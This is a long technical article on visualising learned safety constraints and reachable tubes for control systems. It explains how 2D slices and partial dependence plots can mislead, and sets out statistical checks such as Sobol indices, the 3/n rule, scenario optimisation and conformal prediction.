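| Swimmer | 10 + 2 | x at most 0.5 | 59% |

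The plots and rates do not match exactly. The plots show two variants of the method, VICRL-RS and VICRL-VaR, while the results table lists only VICRL. The pendulum's 39% was the lowest rate among the four methods in the benchmark. On the swimmer, one other method reached 42%.

A curve plotted with a histogram can often show whether the constraint or the policy is wrong, which a violation rate does not. For the swimmer, the curve should rise at 0.5. If it does and the swimmer still spends time beyond 0.5, the constraint is right and the policy violates it. If the curve rises only at 0.8 and the histogram stops there, the policy satisfies the learned constraint, but that constraint is wrong.

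A plot meant to explain the pendulum's 39% should cover only a few hundredths on either side of zero. The cart earns the full reward only at positions of −0.01 or less, and the true constraint forbids positions below −0.015, so the best positions lie in a strip 0.005 wide. On an axis from −1 to 1 with 200 points, the points are about 0.01 apart, and the whole strip can fall between two of them. A learned boundary at −0.02 would look correct on such a plot, but a cart that settled at −0.018 would break the true constraint in every run.

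A user who did not know that x was the relevant input would have had to check 12 curves for the swimmer and 121 for the Ant. If the learned constraint were perfect, the x curve would have a step and all the others would be flat. But other inputs may be correlated with x in the training data. If the learner swims fastest just after it passes 0.5, for example, the network can partly use speed as a stand-in for position. Danger would then rise on several curves, with no clean step on any, and the user might conclude that the robot has a speed limit.

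This user also could not have computed the 59% violation rate, which requires the true constraint. The histogram would still have been available, but without a known boundary it shows only where the robot went.

### Good behaviour under a wrong constraint

The benchmark's grid worlds have only 7 × 7 cells, so each can be drawn in full. Liu and colleagues tested four algorithms on four layouts of forbidden cells and drew the recovered maps next to the true ones. The differences were large. In most settings, the recovered constraint forbade more cells than the true one. Two of the algorithms include a penalty against forbidding too much, but it had little effect.

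Three of the four algorithms still produced policies that closely matched the expert's, probably because most of the wrongly forbidden cells lay away from the route to the goal and so didn't affect the policy. Those cells would matter if the goal were moved. Anyone who looked only at reward and violations would have concluded that the algorithms had learned the right constraint.

A more accurate constraint can also fail to produce better imitation. In the Half-Cheetah robot experiment in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, the new method's constraint had an error of 0.05, compared with 0.35 for the method by Anwar and colleagues. Yet the older method's policy imitated the expert more closely, with a distance of 7.5 from the expert's pattern of visits, compared with 10.2 for the new method. The results varied so much between training runs that this difference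 in imitation may be due to chance.

Two other experiments in that paper show how training conditions affect a map of the constraint. In one grid world, the error of the learned constraint fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when the researchers made 10% of the moves go in a random direction. They attribute this to the wider range of cells visited. When half the moves were random, the demonstrations became too noisy and the error returned to 0.08.

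The other experiment varied the budget for the average total of c per run. Raising it from 0.99 to 2.99 and then 5.99 gave more cells a high danger value, although the true constraint stayed the same. With a larger budget, the expert's route can include cells with high values. The caption of such a map should therefore state the budget as well as the threshold.

### A region larger than the obstacle

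Every experiment with a known answer so far compared the learned constraint with the failure set. Qadri and colleagues argue that this comparison works only for agile machines, which can stop or turn so quickly that the backward reachable tube is hardly larger than the failure set. They note that studies of inverse constraint learning commonly use such machines, and that this gives the impression that the method always recovers the failure set.

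The proof uses the fact that demonstrations can't show whether an expert is avoiding the failure set or the whole tube. The rest of the proof concerns the classifier. In the first round the learner has no constraint, and its objective includes a term favouring random actions, which makes it visit every state. The expert visits every state except those in the tube. The ratio of learner visits to expert visits is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else, so the states with infinite c are exactly those in the tube.

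To test this with imperfect training, the researchers simulated two cars near a round obstacle of radius 1. Both cars move forward at a default speed of 0.6. The agile car can raise or lower its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5, while the non-agile car is limited to 0.7 for both. A disturbance can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

The tubes differ because the cars reverse and turn at different speeds. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, which is faster than the disturbance can push it forward. The non-agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance carries it towards the obstacle unless it turns away in time. A quarter turn takes it 2.2 units of time, compared with 1.0 for the agile car. The non-agile car's tube therefore extends much further in front of the obstacle.

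The shape of a slice also depends on the heading at which it is taken. The non-agile car's tube bulges to the left of the obstacle when the car faces right and to the right when it faces left, while the obstacle is the same disc at every heading. Comparing two slices at opposite headings is therefore a simple way to test which one the network has learned. If the unsafe region stays a disc of radius 1, the network has learned the obstacle, and if a bulge switches sides, it has learned something like the tube.

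Qadri and colleagues trained a constraint c for each car on about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They drew the region where c exceeded 0.6 and compared it with the tube from a grid-based solver. The learned regions resembled the tubes. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the experts rarely visited. Experts who kept a cautious distance could also have enlarged the learned regions.

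The paper also reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores to support this claim, but they are a poor test of it because, according to the caption, they compare the learned region with the true failure set, not with the tube. If the tube covered 5 square units on some slice and the obstacle covered 3.1, a learned region that matched the tube perfectly would have a precision of only 62% against the obstacle. High precision for the non-agile car would therefore count against the claim. The caption may name the wrong set, but until that is clear, the resemblance between the plotted regions is better evidence.

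The learned constraint depends on the vehicle because the tube does. Qadri and colleagues work out the consequences by reasoning, without a further experiment. A constraint learned from a non-agile car is too strict for an agile one, because it forbids states from which the agile car could escape. If the constraint is learned from a very agile car, it forbids little more than the obstacle itself, and a policy for a slower car can use it without loss as long as training makes the policy satisfy it throughout the run.

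They also expect a non-agile car to be too cautious when it uses a constraint from a moderately agile one. This seems mistaken if, as they assume, the non-agile car's tube contains the other car's. The non-agile car is then bound to fail from every state the borrowed constraint forbids, so avoiding those states is not excessive caution. A slice of the borrowed constraint would still be misleading, because it would colour as safe some states from which the non-agile car can no longer avoid failure.

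They suggest that learning one constraint for each of several different vehicles and taking the lowest value at every point could recover the obstacle. A state would then count as unsafe only if no vehicle could escape from it. But if even one network wrongly classifies a dangerous state as safe, the combined unsafe set will omit that state.

### Slices of a learned value function

When the failure set is known, a network can learn the tube directly from the system's dynamics. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, trained a network to approximate the safety value function without any examples of correct values. The training loss has two parts:

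- At the end of the time horizon, the value must equal the signed distance to the failure set, which is known.
- At earlier times, the network's output must satisfy the reachability equation at randomly chosen states.

Training starts at the end of the horizon and gradually works backwards. A low loss means that the equation nearly holds at the sampled states. It does not directly measure the error in the boundary, so plotting the boundary against a known solution is a valuable extra test.

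A standard problem for this test has two identical vehicles moving at the same constant speed. One tries to cause a collision, the other tries to avoid it, and each controls only its turning. In relative coordinates, the problem has three inputs, two for position and one for heading. The failure set contains all states in which the vehicles are closer together than a fixed distance. Researchers often use this problem because they can compute its tube almost analytically.

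A slice over relative position has to fix the relative heading and the time remaining, because the network takes both as inputs. A longer horizon gives the attacking vehicle more opportunities, so the tube stays the same or grows. A slice with a short horizon may look reassuring only because it leaves too little time for a collision.

The choice of heading affects how hard the test is, because the true tube has dents and, in places, sharp edges. A smooth network tends to round off such edges, so a slice through one is a harder test than a slice through a smooth part. Bansal and Tomlin use sine functions in their network because the reachability equation depends on the gradients of the value function, which ReLU networks represent poorly. Sine networks can also have trouble near complicated boundaries, as the severe ripples in the 2026 slices showed.

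With more vehicles, there is usually no exact solution for comparison. A vehicle on a plane needs two coordinates and a heading, so three vehicles require nine inputs. Bansal and Tomlin also applied their method to a nine-input collision problem with several vehicles. Analysing each pair separately and calling a state unsafe if any pair is unsafe takes less computation, but it can miss dangers that only arise when all the vehicles interact.

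In an extended version of the braking example, a car 4 metres long is travelling at 20 metres per second in a single lane, with a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead and a truck travelling 10 metres behind it at the same speed. Both drivers take 0.5 seconds to react. The car brakes with μ = 0.8, and the truck with the equivalent of μ = 0.5.

| Pair | Room available | Room needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
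| Car and obstacle | 40 m | 35.5 m | Safe |
| Truck and obstacle | 54 m | 50.8 m | Safe |
| Car and truck | 10 m | None, if the car keeps driving | Safe |

Every pair is safe, but a collision is unavoidable. When the truck has stopped, only 3.2 metres remain between it and the obstacle, which is too short for the 4-metre car. The car can avoid the obstacle by braking or the truck by driving on, but not both.

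A slice over the car's speed and its gap to the obstacle would show this danger only if the anchor placed the truck close behind the car. If the truck were far back, the boundary would be the same as on an empty road.

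## How a slice misleads

A slice can be correct at every point and still hide a danger, as the truck example showed. This can happen with only three inputs and a one-term formula.

### Interactions that disappear

Suppose a learned constraint is c = x₁x₂x₃, with each input between −1 and 1. Fixing any one input at zero makes c zero for all values of the other two, so all three pairwise slices through the centre are flat, although c ranges from −1 to 1 over the cube. If points with c above 0.1 are unsafe, about 20% of the cube is unsafe, and none of it appears on the three plots.

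In practice, the anchor is likely to be zero, because normalising the inputs puts the average state there. Looking more closely around the anchor doesn't help, since all the first and second derivatives of c are zero there. Partial dependence also fails if the inputs are independent and centred on zero, because positive and negative values of the hidden input cancel. The worst-case projection succeeds because it equals |x₁x₂|, which reaches 1 at the corners.

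A viewer can catch this problem by comparing the values on the slice with the values of c at recorded states. If the recorded values vary widely but the slice is almost one colour, the plotted inputs probably matter only at other anchors. This comparison only works with a fixed colour scale. If each slice is scaled to its own range, the slice at x₃ = 0.1, where c runs only from −0.1 to 0.1, looks identical to the one at x₃ = 1.

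Some interactions reverse a slope instead of removing it. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to 3x₁ − 6x₂ plus noise, with another 12x₂ added whenever x₃ was zero or more. The slope along x₂ is therefore 6 when x₃ is at least zero and −6 otherwise. They trained a random forest on 1,000 simulated records, and its partial dependence on x₂ was almost flat. A slice of the formula would show a clear slope, but only one of the two, and moving the anchor from x₃ = 0.01 to x₃ = −0.01 would reverse it. Someone who saw a single slice would have no reason to suspect the other slope, so a small change of anchor is worth trying even when a slice looks sensible.

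### Small unsafe regions

With nine inputs, an unsafe region can span a fifth of every input's range and still be almost impossible to find by plotting random slices. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1 and the unsafe set is a ball of radius 0.1 inside the nine-dimensional cube of inputs. A slice shows two inputs over their full range and fixes the other seven at a random anchor a. The chance that the slice meets the ball can be worked out in four steps.

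1. Write the centre of the ball as (m_s, m_h), where m_s holds its shown values and m_h its hidden ones. A point s on the slice lies at a squared distance of |s − m_s|² + |a − m_h|² from the centre.
2. The closest point on the slice is s = m_s, which is always on the plot because the ball lies inside the cube. Its distance from the centre is |a − m_h|.
3. The slice therefore meets the ball exactly when a lies within 0.1 of m_h, which means inside a seven-dimensional ball of radius 0.1.
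4. The anchor is equally likely to be anywhere in a seven-dimensional cube of volume 1, so the probability equals the volume of that ball:

(16π³/105) × 0.1⁷ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁷.

The chance that a random slice meets the ball is 4.7 in 10 million, whichever two inputs are on the axes. A viewer would need about 6.3 million random slices for a 95% chance of seeing the ball. At one second per slice, viewing them would take 73 days without a break. Even the largest ball that fits in the cube, with a radius of 0.5, meets only 3.7% of random slices.

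A slab of the same thickness is easy to find. Suppose a state is unsafe when the sum of its nine inputs is within 0.3 of 4.5. The unsafe region is then a tilted slab 0.2 thick, and about 91% of random slices meet it. The two plotted inputs can add anything from 0 to 2 to the sum, which is enough to reach the slab from most anchors. A slab one hundredth as thick fills about 0.3% of the cube, yet 81% of random slices still meet it.

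Limits on a single input are also easy to find. Of the 36 possible pairs of axes, 8 include that input, so a full set of pairwise slices shows the limit at any anchor. Random slices are therefore reasonable for finding broad rules but very poor for finding isolated exceptions.

A slice that passes close to a pocket may show a bump in the colours that stays below the threshold. Suppose c falls steadily from 1 at the centre of the ball to 0 at a distance of 0.2, with a threshold of 0.5. If the ball is well inside the cube, the bump appears on 2⁷ = 128 times as many slices as the pocket does, but still on only about 1 in 16,500. A plot of only the threshold contour would not show the bump. If the network's output changes abruptly at the edge of the pocket, there is no bump, and finding the pocket takes a search or a proof.

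### Regions that look separate or joined

Suppose the unsafe set is a doughnut centred at the origin and lying flat in x and y, with z as its height. A slice over x and z at y = 0 shows two separate discs, although the unsafe set is in one piece. If the doughnut is the safe region instead, the same slice makes a machine in one disc look trapped there, when it could reach the other disc by changing y and going round the ring.

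Moving the anchor exposes the mistake. As y rises from 0, the discs approach each other, and at y = 0.7 they merge.

An exact slice cannot do the opposite and show separate unsafe regions as connected, because any path through the unsafe area on the plot is also a path through the full unsafe set. But a projection can. If the doughnut is cut in half and one half is raised by 2 units, the worst-case projection onto x and y still shows a complete ring, although the halves no longer touch. A viewer would think the ring encloses the safe area in the middle, but a machine could leave by passing under the raised half. Recording the value of z that produces the maximum at each point would reveal the gap, because this value jumps by 2 where the halves appear to join. A coarse grid can also join regions on a slice by skipping a narrow gap between them.

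A slice may also show a safe path that the machine can't follow. For example, a plot of a robot's position at zero velocity might show a safe corridor between two rooms, but the corridor could be unsafe at every speed the robot would use to travel along it. The machine can follow a path as drawn on a slice only if the hidden inputs can stay at the anchor along the way.

Two unsafe regions may also meet at a pass, a saddle point from which c rises towards the regions in one direction and falls in all the others. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) report in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* that slices in random directions usually fail to show saddle points. They studied loss functions, which measure a network's error as its weights change, but the geometry applies to any smooth function. On average, the curvature of a random slice equals the sum of the curvatures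 in all the original directions.

With nine inputs, a pass might have a curvature of 1 in one direction and −1 in the other eight. The sum is −7, so most random slices through the pass, about 9 in 10, show a lone peak where two regions actually meet. When upward and downward curvatures cancel, a slice can look almost flat. A slice that looks flat around a safe state is therefore weak evidence that c stays low nearby.

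Drawing more random slices corrects the impression slowly. In the examples in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), it took between 1,000 and 10,000 random slices to bring the average curvatures close to their expected values. However, a single slice on which c rises shows that the point isn't a peak. Böttcher and Wheeler recommend aligning the slice with the directions of strongest upward and downward curvature, which shows the saddle directly.

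### Colours without data

The colours of a slice don't fade in the off-data region, and they can be strongest there. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, so along any line away from the data its output eventually rises or falls at a constant rate (or stays constant). If the output then passes through a sigmoid, a steady rise or fall brings it close to 1 or 0.

In the driving log, the snow records stop at 12 metres per second. Suppose the input to the sigmoid is zero at that speed and rises by 0.5 for each extra metre per second. At 25 metres per second, the network returns more than 0.99, the deepest red on the plot, although the log contains no snow records at that speed. This output happens to be correct. If the input had been falling at the same rate at the edge of the data, the network would have returned less than 0.01, an equally deep blue. Viewers should be suspicious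 of colours that grow stronger as the overlaid records thin out.

When a constraint is learned from demonstrations, the training data may not determine the right colour for a point on the slice. The expert's total of c includes only the states the expert visited, so c can change anywhere else and still fit the demonstrations equally well.

The task's reward supplies some of the missing evidence. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the full set of constraints compatible with an expert's behaviour. These constraints must penalise moves that differ from the expert's choice and would have earned more reward, but they need not penalise moves that would have earned less, since the expert would have avoided those anyway.

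Suppose a robot can take three routes, with rewards of 10, 8 and 5, and the expert takes the one worth 8. Any constraint that explains this choice must forbid the route worth 10. It can permit or forbid the route worth 5, because the expert's choice is the best permitted route either way. A map of the constraint could therefore show this third route as either permitted or forbidden.

The regulariser, a penalty that training adds to favour some constraints over others, often settles the matter. The method of Kim and colleagues allows a wide choice of penalties. Suppose c has a separate value for each state and the penalty is (k/2)(c(x) − m)², which pulls every value towards a default m. With ρ again measuring how often each party visits x, the best constraint is then

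c(x) = m + [ρ_learner(x) − ρ_expert(x)]/k.

In states that neither party visits, c equals the default, m. With a threshold of 0.5, the plot colours all of these states safe if m is 0 and unsafe if m is 1, even though the data are the same. A neural network shares weights across states, so the values at neighbouring states also affect c at unvisited ones, in a way that depends on the architecture.

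Training that encourages random actions sends the learner into every state it can reach, which favours the overly strict constraints described earlier. The slice then fills with red, even though the data contain no more evidence of danger.

A slice can also mislead if the assumed reward is wrong. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so these methods usually treat the reward as known. If the expert avoided a shortcut because it was uncomfortable, but the assumed reward leaves out comfort, the slice shows the shortcut in red, as if it were unsafe.

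Where retrained networks disagree, the colours in a slice are arbitrary. Molnar and colleagues trained ten random forests on separate samples of 100 records and plotted partial dependence curves for an input that had no effect on the outcome. The curves differed between forests, so any one of them could have been misleading. For a constraint, the regulariser should change between runs as well as the random starting weights. Otherwise the networks may agree away from the data only because the regulariser gives them the same default.

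### Averages over impossible combinations

Partial dependence extrapolates more when a shown input is correlated with a hidden one. Suppose the two always lie within 0.1 of each other and the hidden input's recorded values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a shown value of 0.9, only hidden values from 0.8 to 1 could occur, about a fifth of the records. The other four fifths of the average come from extrapolation.

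If c averages 0.9 over the realistic combinations and 0.15 over the others, the curve has a height of

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30.

With a threshold of 0.5, the plot shows a safe value at a point where realistic states are, on average, well inside the unsafe range.

A scatterplot of the shown input against each hidden one shows which combinations of values have no data. The correlation coefficient is less reliable because it measures only straight-line relationships. If one input is distributed symmetrically around zero and another equals its square, their correlation is zero even though the first determines the second. Molnar and colleagues also point out that evenly spaced grid points can be unrealistic even when the inputs are independent. If a log contains ordinary speeds and one extreme outlier, most of the evenly spaced points fall at speeds nobody recorded. They recommend placing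 the grid points at quantiles of the data or at values sampled from it.

Correlated inputs can mislead even when the model extrapolates perfectly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a classifier with two inputs. The first contains the signal plus noise. The second contains only noise, but that noise is correlated with the noise in the first, so the best classifier uses it to cancel some of the interference. The partial dependence on the second input is a line with slope

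−α r s₁/s₂,

where r is the correlation between the two noises, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations and α is a positive scaling factor. The line slopes whenever r isn't zero, although the second input on its own carries no information about the class.

A robot might have a distance sensor that picks up vibration and a second sensor that measures only the vibration. A good constraint would use the second reading to correct the first. The constraint's partial dependence plot would show danger changing with vibration, and a viewer could conclude that vibration is dangerous or even protective. Recorded failures would contradict that conclusion if they were equally common at every level of vibration.

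### Plots altered on purpose

The more weight an average gives to unrealistic combinations, the easier it is to manipulate. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) altered models so that their partial dependence plots hid what the models were doing. An altered model keeps its original outputs for realistic cases but gives different outputs for combinations that rarely or never occur. The plot averages over both, so the outputs for the unrealistic ones offset the pattern in the realistic ones. *When AI Transparency Backfires*, by Huang and Hooker, gives the example of a young driver with decades of driving history.

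They tested the attack on two real datasets and a simulated one. COMPAS is a dataset about whether offenders in Florida committed further crimes.

| Data | Records | Plots altered | Relevant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French car insurance claims | 99,918 | Driver's age, vehicle value | 0.92 (driver's age and age of licence) |
| COMPAS | About 5,850 | Age, race | −0.58 (the strongest involving age) |
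| Simulation with six inputs | Not given | One input with an effect, one without | 0.3 (every pair) |

On both real datasets, the attack nearly flattened the plots while the models kept nearly all their original predictions. In the simulation, it flattened the plot of an input that mattered and produced a rising line for one that didn't. The altered model there kept 92% of its original predictions on average, so the attack can work when correlations are weak but numerous. Treating more cases as unusual generally brings the plot closer to the attacker's target, but it also changes more of the real predictions. The attack assumes that the auditor can't inspect the code, and it requires the targeted input to depend on the others.

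A learned constraint would be open to the same attack, because partial dependence averages its outputs in the same way. Defenders of slices reply that a slice remains exact where it is drawn, because it doesn't average and so an output in one place can't offset an output in another. At a recorded anchor, and at realistic states around it, the slice shows what the constraint returns in real use. An attacker could change those values only by changing the behaviour that the attack is supposed to preserve.

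Xin and colleagues' results on COMPAS support this reply. When they drew a curve for every record (a set of one-dimensional slices), the altered model's curves looked abnormal. This was much harder to see in curves for the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a summary of the slices is a poor substitute for plotting them all. They also warn that a modified attack might make the individual curves less conspicuous. In their simulation, each input's importance scores became more variable after the attack, which is another possible clue.

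Slices also resist an earlier attack by Baniecki and colleagues, which changes the data behind the plot but not the model. Once a reviewer has fixed an anchor, the slice does not depend on a dataset. If the anchor is a record from the data, though, the reviewer has to trust that record.

The reply has limits. At unrealistic states, a slice shows the attacker's outputs as accurately as any others, and a slice with an invented anchor may show only the attacker's outputs. The reviewer also needs to plot the version of the constraint that the machine will run.

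### Slices chosen after the fact

Even an exact slice can make a constraint look better than it is if someone chose the slice because it looked good. Suppose only 5% of a poor constraint's slices look right. Someone who draws 36 of them has an 84% chance (1 − 0.95³⁶) of finding at least one that does. This figure is only a rough guide because it assumes that slices succeed or fail independently, which slices through the same anchor do not.

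Statisticians call this problem p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the ones that worked. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) warn in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that it could reappear in the study of trained models, and note that most methods for scoring the importance of inputs don't adjust for the number of tests. Slices are at least as vulnerable, since people usually judge them by eye.

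A slice can mislead even when nobody intends it to. An engineer who redraws the same slice after every change to the training code, and stops when it looks right, has tuned the constraint to that slice. The constraint may have improved elsewhere too, but the engineer can no longer tell from that slice. Choosing the training run whose slice looks best has a similar effect.

Comparisons between methods are especially easy to bias. Two equally accurate methods will usually each do better on some slices, so the choice of anchor can make either one look better. A critic can also make a constraint look worse than it is by presenting its worst slice as typical.

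A reader should be wary when a caption gives an unusual anchor without a reason, when two methods are plotted at different anchors, or when an axis stops just short of where errors might begin. Redrawing the slice at neighbouring anchors is a quick test. If the learned boundary matches the true one at a heading of 90° but not at 85° or 95°, the match at 90° is weak evidence that the learned constraint is accurate overall.

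## Checks for what the slices leave out

Redrawing a slice at neighbouring anchors tests only those neighbours. Other checks evaluate the constraint at thousands of hidden settings or cover all of them at once. These checks take from a second to several days of computing and give different kinds of assurance.

### How much the hidden inputs matter

A quick calculation shows how much of the variation in c a plot leaves out. Let every input vary at random over its allowed range. The share of the variance left to the hidden inputs is

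R = E[Var(c | s)] / Var(c),

where Var(c | s) is the variance of c when the shown inputs stay at s and only the hidden ones vary, and E averages this over all shown points. If R is 0, the hidden inputs have no effect. If R is 1, the average of c is the same everywhere on the plot. R is one of the Sobol indices, which divide a function's variance among its inputs.

To estimate it:

1. Draw n shown points, and draw two independent hidden settings, h and h′, for each.
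2. Evaluate c(s, h) and c(s, h′) for every point.
3. Average the squared differences between the two values and halve the result. This estimates E[Var(c | s)].
4. Divide by the variance of all 2n values.

Evaluating the constraint at 10,000 points, with two settings of the hidden inputs for each, takes 20,000 evaluations, half as many as one 200 × 200 slice. If the hidden inputs are correlated with the shown ones, both settings should come from records with shown values similar to the point's.

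The calculation detects interactions that disappear from slices. In the earlier example c = x₁x₂x₃, R is 100% for every pair of axes.

This check works less well for the braking car. Let the speed v range from 0 to 30 metres per second and the gap d from 0 to 150 metres, with friction and reaction time over their usual ranges and every value equally likely. The variance of c is then 3,726 square metres, of which the gap accounts for 50%, speed for 38% and the hidden inputs for 11%. But at 20 metres per second, the hidden inputs can move the boundary from 32.7 to 131.9 metres, a factor of four. A reviewer who saw only the variance shares could reasonably but wrongly conclude that a plot of gap against speed shows nearly everything.

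Variance is a poor guide to where a safety boundary lies because the formula does not include the threshold. Most of the variance comes from states far from the boundary, which are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Extending the gap axis to 300 metres would cut R to 4.5% without moving any boundary.

A better measure is the boundary spread, the distance between the nearest and farthest positions of the boundary as the hidden inputs vary. For the braking car, it is 30 metres at a speed of 10 metres per second, 99 metres at 20 and 208 metres at 30. For a network, one can take 30 speeds and 1,000 settings of the hidden inputs, and find each boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Eleven halvings locate each boundary to within 0.1 metres, so the whole calculation takes about 330,000 evaluations. If c might cross the threshold more than once, a coarse scan is needed first.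 Sampled settings can miss the extremes, so the true spread may be larger.

If no axis has convenient units, one can report the share of the plot where changing the hidden variables can change whether a point is classified as safe. For the braking car, this share is 38%, compared with 11% for the variance.

Ballester-Ripoll, Halter and Pajarola (2024), in *High-dimensional scalar function visualization using principal parameterizations*, visualise Sobol's analysis. They take all the functions that result from fixing one or more inputs and project them onto curves and surfaces in three dimensions. For a constraint, it would make sense to first replace the value of c with 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe, so that the analysis takes the threshold into account.

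### Random samples and the 3/n rule

Suppose a reviewer draws n random states that the constraint permits, simulates the machine from each one and sees no crash. If a share p of all permitted states leads to a crash, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% after 3,000 clean runs. If one of the n runs crashes, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if two crash, it rises to about 6.3/n.

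The rule does not depend on the number of inputs, so it works as well for 113 inputs as for 3. It also protects against slices chosen because they looked good, since nobody picks the states.

The samples must be independent, however. Three thousand frames from 30 drives may be worth little more than 30 samples, which would put the limit at 10%. The samples must also be new, because an engineer who fixes the constraint at every state that caused a crash can't use the same states to show that it now works.

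The rule also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Suppose the constraint wrongly permits a dangerous ball of radius 0.1 in the nine-dimensional cube of the previous section. The ball fills 3.3 billionths of the cube, so a reviewer would need about 900 million samples for a 95% chance of hitting it, still far fewer than the 250 billion or so evaluations that random slices would take. Three million clean samples would correctly put the error rate below one in a million without revealing the ball.

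Suppose that the ball lies on a shortcut to the goal. Training rewards the policy for taking the shortcut, and the constraint permits it, so the policy may enter the ball on every run. The constraint would then fail on 100% of the policy's runs, even though its error rate on random states is only 3.3 in a billion. Any policy that maximises reward tends to find such errors, because the reward is often high in wrongly permitted regions.

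A reviewer should draw a second sample from the states that the trained policy visits, and redraw it whenever the policy changes. If a simulator is available, a third sample can come from the region the data doesn't cover.

### Searching for the setting that changes the verdict

For a slice with anchor a, let A(h) be the share of the plot where the verdict at hidden setting h differs from the verdict at a. A search looks for the allowed setting with the largest A(h), which a random sample could miss.

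1. Record the slice's verdicts on a coarse grid, such as 20 × 20 points.
2. Start from many different hidden settings and adjust each one to increase A(h). Verdicts jump between 0 and 1, so a gradient-based search needs to replace them with a sigmoid of c − τ.
3. Check that the best setting could really occur.
4. Draw the slice there, with the original contour on top for comparison.

With 50 starting settings and 100 adjustments each, this takes 2 million evaluations. For the braking car, a search from the dry anchor ends at μ = 0.2 and T = 1.5. The slice there reverses the verdict on 37% of the plot, always from safe to unsafe. The slice at the packed-snow anchor from the driving log reverses only 21%, so the search finds a harsher case than any in the log.

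An unsafe pocket covers too little area to affect A(h) much. To find one, the search should instead maximise c over all hidden settings and all points that the slice marks as safe. This is the same calculation as for the worst-case projection, but it returns one state instead of a plot.

The search's success depends on how c changes around the pocket. In the earlier example of a pocket with a bump, c began to rise at a distance of 0.2 from the centre. About one random start in 590,000 falls within that distance and can follow the rise, whereas only one random sample in 300 million lands in the pocket itself. If c jumps abruptly at the pocket's edge, there is no slope to follow, and the search does no better than random sampling.

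Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe SoundnessBench, a set of test problems whose designers trained networks to have violations that are hard to find with standard gradient searches. Every problem in the 2025 set contained a violation, so any tool that reported a problem as free of violations was wrong.

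One entrant in the same competition, SobolBox, samples the input space evenly, improves the most extreme samples with a local search and treats a failure to find a violation as proof that the network is safe. It gave 1,494 answers, of which the organisers judged 55 to be wrong. When they also accepted violations that held only within a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong answers rose to 437, and all the additional ones were claims of safety. Those cases were extremely close calls, but a reviewer can't tell from a failed search how close it came to a violation. Such a search therefore gives only weak reassurance, although one that does find a violation gives the reviewer a concrete state to examine.

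### Statistical guarantees for a learned tube

The 3/n rule measures an error rate but does not reduce it. Scenario optimisation uses random samples both to test a learned safety value function and to correct it. Lin and Bansal applied it to functions trained with DeepReach, the method from the section on published plots, in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022).

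The learned value function V is negative inside the tube, and it also gives a policy that steers towards higher values. If a state is safe according to V but the policy crashes from there, either the value or the policy is wrong, and the state should not count as safe. The method therefore raises the cut-off δ above which states count as safe.

1. Start with δ so low that every state counts as safe.
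2. Draw N random states with V above δ.
3. Simulate the policy from each of them.
4. If any run fails, raise δ to the highest V among the failed states and return to step 2.
5. If no run fails, stop. The corrected safe set contains all states with V above δ.

The user chooses ε, the largest acceptable share of unsafe states in the corrected set, and β, the acceptable chance that the guarantee is false because the sample was unlucky. The number of samples per round must be at least

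N = (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

Lin and Bansal used ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which gives N = 75,683 simulations. Very high confidence adds relatively few simulations because N depends on β only through a logarithm, but halving ε doubles N. The procedure usually finished within three or four rounds.

They then tested each corrected set on a million new samples.

| System | Inputs | Reduction in the safe set | Failures per million |
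|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding a disc, undertrained network | 3 | Not given | 3 |
| Car avoiding a disc, well-trained network | 3 | 0% | 32 |
| Three cars avoiding each other | 9 | 26% | 5 |
| Rocket reaching a landing zone | 6 | Not given | 5 |

All four rates are far below the guaranteed limit of 1,000 per million.

The undertrained network shows why random sampling should be used alongside slices. Lin and Bansal stopped its training after 8,000 passes instead of 100,000 and drew slices at three headings. The learned tube was nearly accurate at two of them but too small at the third, which was close to π. A viewer who had seen only the two good slices would have approved the network, whereas random sampling covers every heading.

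However, the correction applied one cut-off to the whole state space, so the errors near π also enlarged the tube at headings where it was already accurate. Lin and Bansal trained a second network to predict where errors were likely, sorted the states into ten groups and corrected each group separately. This increased the volume of the safe set by 35%.

A single bad sample can also force a large correction. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If k of N samples fail, the guarantee holds for any ε and β with

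Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{N−i} ≤ β.

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is ε. With k = 0 and β = 0.05, this is the 3/n rule. For the three cars, lowering the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the safe share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81.

**Conformal prediction** reaches the same guarantee by ranking the samples.

1. Draw N states from the proposed safe set and simulate each one.
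2. Score each run by how close it came to failure, so that failed runs score zero or more, and sort the scores.
3. Consider a new state drawn in the same way. Its score is equally likely to fall in any of the N + 1 positions among the sorted scores.
4. If k runs failed, N − k of these positions lie below the highest safe score. The new state is therefore safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1).

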